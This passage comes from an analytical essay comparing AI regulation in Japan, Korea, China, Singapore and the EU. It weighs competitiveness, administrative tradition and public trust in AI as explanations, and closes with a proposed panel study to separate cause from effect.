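Governments that want a strong AI industry have a reason to avoid burdening it. The best evidence that this motive affects the rules is Japan's change of course between early 2024 and early 2025. According to Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by CSIS, the governing party and a government strategy team recommended rules for large models in the first half of 2024. By the end of the year, the Draghi report on European competitiveness had raised doubts about strict regulation in Europe, and Trump had won the American election after promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

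Habuka treats the repeal as a precedent for Japan, but it came too late to have started the change. The study group had already argued for soft law in its draft of 26 December 2024, almost four weeks before Trump took office, though Japanese officials may have anticipated the repeal.

Habuka also points out that Japan's governing party lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. This can't be the full explanation either, because Korea's parliament passed its AI Act 12 days after impeaching the president.

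Competition was one reason Korea passed a law. According to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*, the government promoted the Act to make the country's AI more competitive as well as more trustworthy. Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reports that Jo, who proposed the new parliament's first AI bill, argued that Korea had no legal basis for supporting or regulating the industry while global competition grew. According to MLex, the first amendment, which parliament approved before the Act took effect, provided a legal basis for new government AI projects and did not change the disputed penalties.

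All four governments want to compete in AI, so this aim cannot explain why their rules differ. It better explains why Korea's fines are small and why Japan moved away from binding rules in 2024.

### Administrative tradition

Japanese companies may obey guidance that carries no legal penalty. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", because they could lose contracts if they ignored it. Schwab and colleagues also found that the provisions of a 2026 guideline on government procurement of AI read as requirements, although the guideline creates no legally enforceable duty.

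If this is right, Japan's government gave up less by choosing soft law than a government elsewhere would have. That would also weaken the popular claim that public attitudes explain the choice, because officials could rely on companies to comply whether or not the public liked AI.

However, this account comes from one interviewee, and Japanese officials have lost some confidence in it. They proposed penalties partly because some businesses had not cooperated with investigations. Foreign companies, which supply much of Japan's AI, may also interpret a ministry's guidance differently from Japanese ones.

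The practice also exists in Korea, where the financial regulator has issued AI guidelines that are formally soft law. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless count some of the guidelines' provisions as enforceable because the regulator already supervises the companies concerned. A bank that ignores them can expect questions at its next inspection. Tradition may explain why Japan found soft law sufficient for so long, but Korea had similar tools and still passed a binding Act.

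### Party control in China

China's political system explains its rules better than any single cause explains the rules of another country. The Communist Party wants to control public information, so the state needs power over the services that produce and spread it. This is why China requires chatbots to be registered, bans political content and regulates humanoid robots more lightly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* also notes that China builds its AI rules on existing cybersecurity and data law, and added AI provisions to its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

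Public preferences match part of this system. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred government authority to company self-regulation and national rules to international ones. But Americans, Britons and Germans also preferred government authority, and the American government doesn't follow that preference. So the agreement between the Chinese public and its government isn't good evidence that the government was responding to public opinion.

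Party control can't explain the other three countries, and authoritarian government is not necessary for binding rules, as Korea and the EU show.

### Dependence on foreign models

A country that relies on foreign AI may hesitate to regulate its suppliers. Japan relies heavily on foreign models. Habuka reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, many Japanese technology companies quickly built their own versions of it. The government warned its ministries about the model but placed no specific restrictions on private companies.

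Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", including Japan, Korea, Singapore and the EU. None has a company that has trained a frontier model, by published estimates of computing power. Only 22% of the provisions the study recorded are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty has a binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models.

But dependence can also make binding rules politically easier. Korea's duties for high-performance AI start at roughly the computing power that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier. By their estimates, no Korean model had reached it by July 2026, so for now those duties mainly affect foreign companies. Japan's proposed penalties would also cover foreign providers. The United States and China both have frontier developers but regulate them in opposite ways. Dependence may therefore have more effect on which companies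 a government regulates than on how strictly it regulates them.

### Singapore as a small state

Singapore is a small market, so a global company could leave it at little cost. Its government has reason to offer companies clear guidance and a welcoming environment, and to influence other countries' standards by writing good guidance early. It published its framework for AI agents in January 2026, when most governments had nothing similar. It also plans to spend S$1 billion on AI over five years and to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028.

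Other small, rich states have made similar choices. In Schwab and colleagues' data, Israel has no binding instrument on general-purpose AI, and the only binding provisions in the United Arab Emirates come from data protection rules in a financial zone in Dubai. Switzerland has one instrument, which isn't binding. An expert attributed this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU's law, which applies to Swiss companies that sell in the EU.

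There is little direct evidence that Singapore chose voluntary AI guidelines because it is a small market, since its officials explain the policy by citing innovation and trust, not the country's size. Singapore is also willing to impose duties on global companies when it thinks the matter is important enough, as it did with election deepfakes. Japan, a far larger market, also chose voluntary guidelines.

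### The EU's example

Korea's law resembles the EU's in its details. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU and Korea define the AI they regulate partly by the computing power used to train it. Korea's threshold is ten times the one the EU uses for its strictest duties.

OECD (2026) dates the first Korean AI bill to July 2020, before the European Commission published its proposal for an AI law in April 2021. The bill also predates the chatbot and deepfake scandals that Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes when explaining the social risks behind the law. The EU's example and the scandals may have influenced the final law's contents, but they did not start the effort to pass one.

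Scholars disagree about how far the EU's rules will spread. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that the AI Act will influence other countries less than the EU's data protection law did, because companies had to rebuild their systems to protect data but can sell the same AI model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Others argue that the EU's safety measures for the largest models apply to the model itself, so companies will follow them worldwide.

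Japan did not follow the EU's example, and other countries may now be more cautious because in 2026 the EU revised its timetable for several duties on high-risk AI systems.

### Do rules shape attitudes?

Rules may also affect attitudes. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of what makes people trust AI, using answers from all 47 countries, and estimated the relative strength of four influences.

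| Influence on trust in AI | Strength |
|---|---|
| Belief that safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 |

In the model, which accounted for 79% of the variation in trust, confidence in safeguards and institutions was by far the strongest predictor. If the model is right, a government that convinces people its safeguards work will make them more comfortable with AI. This supports the idea that China's strict rules may have contributed to its people's enthusiasm for AI.

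But the researchers chose which way cause and effect ran in their model. They questioned each person once, so the data would look much the same if people who already trusted AI assumed that the safeguards must be good. The model also measures what people believe about safeguards, not what the law contains, and most respondents knew of no AI rules in their country. Among high earners, 69% thought existing rules were adequate, compared with 28% of low earners. Rich and poor people in a country mostly live under the same laws, so something other than the law probably accounts for much of this judgement.

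People's opinion of their government may affect their satisfaction with AI safeguards more than whether its AI rules are binding. China ranks highest on both trust in AI and satisfaction with safeguards, followed by Singapore, Korea and Japan. People in Singapore, which has voluntary guidance, were more satisfied than people in Korea, although Korea's Act had not taken effect when Gillespie and colleagues did their survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cites research from Singapore that links acceptance of autonomous AI systems to trust in the government to regulate.

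New laws don't reliably reassure people. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average satisfaction with safeguards did not change. In Germany it fell from 41% to 31%, although the EU's AI Act had come into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply, so the German result is only a partial test.

Rules can also affect how much more regulation people want. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, whether people thought EU rules went far enough was one of the strongest predictors of their support for legal requirements. This fits Soroka and Wlezien's thermostat model, in which public demand for more regulation falls as regulation increases.

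### Evidence from larger groups of countries

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined Gillespie and colleagues' results for 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries accepted and trusted AI more. Each extra point on the index was associated with a trust score 0.179 points lower on a seven-point scale.

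When Kiss and Rosa-García accounted for income, education, age and knowledge of AI, the link shrank to 0.044 points and was no longer statistically significant. The links with acceptance of AI and with its perceived trustworthiness also shrank but remained significant. The results were similar when they excluded China and three other undemocratic countries, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

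China and Japan are about six points apart on the democracy index and 1.5 points apart on trust in AI. The simple estimate would therefore account for about 1.1 points of the gap in trust, and the estimate with all the controls for about 0.3. From least to most democratic on the index, the four countries are China, Singapore, Korea and Japan, which is also their order from most to least trust in AI.

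The political system could thus shape both attitudes and rules. A one-party state may have binding AI rules because it wants control, and a trusting public because of propaganda, censorship or habits of deference. Attitudes and rules would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their study shows only correlations, that a sample of 47 countries allows few control variables, and that online panels may not represent each country equally well. Their study also does not include AI rules.

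Lundgren and Tallberg do compare opinion with policy. They showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. They assigned these features at random, so the results show how each one affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, an effect about four times that of either other feature.

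Lundgren and Tallberg then compared these preferences with the approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and found a systematic mismatch. Neither study tests whether a change in opinion led to a change in rules.

### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would follow about 30 countries for several years. Each year, researchers would ask the same questions about robots and AI separately, and ask how strict the rules should be, not just whether they should be stricter. They would score the rules in force each year, keeping legal force separate from detail, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* recommends. They could then estimate

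change in P(i, t) = a(i) + y(t) + b × W(i, t−1) + c × X(i, t−1) + error

Here P(i, t) is the strictness of the rules in country i in year t, W is the strictness the public wanted a year earlier, and X stands for other causes that change over time, such as AI investment or the party in power. a(i) captures whatever is constant in a country, such as its religious traditions, and y(t) captures events that affect every country, such as the release of ChatGPT. If b is clearly above zero, rules follow opinion. A matching equation that predicts this year's attitudes from last year's rules would test for reverse causation.

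This method can't measure the effect of anything that doesn't change, such as party rule in China. To address this, researchers could compare different kinds of AI within one country. If opinion matters, binding rules should come first for the kinds that worry people most. Singapore doesn't fit this pattern, because people there worried more about deepfake scams than election deepfakes, but the new law covered only election deepfakes.

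An experiment could test the effect of rules on attitudes more directly. Since most people know of no AI rules, researchers could describe the existing ones to a random half of respondents and see whether that half trusted AI more than the other half.

Korea and Japan will soon provide natural experiments. Korea's ministry can start enforcing the AI Basic Act without changing the law, and Japan's government wants to add penalties to a law that has none. Researchers could survey people in both countries before and after these changes, and compare the results with those from countries whose rules did not change. They would need to do the first Korean survey before January 2027, when the grace period could end.
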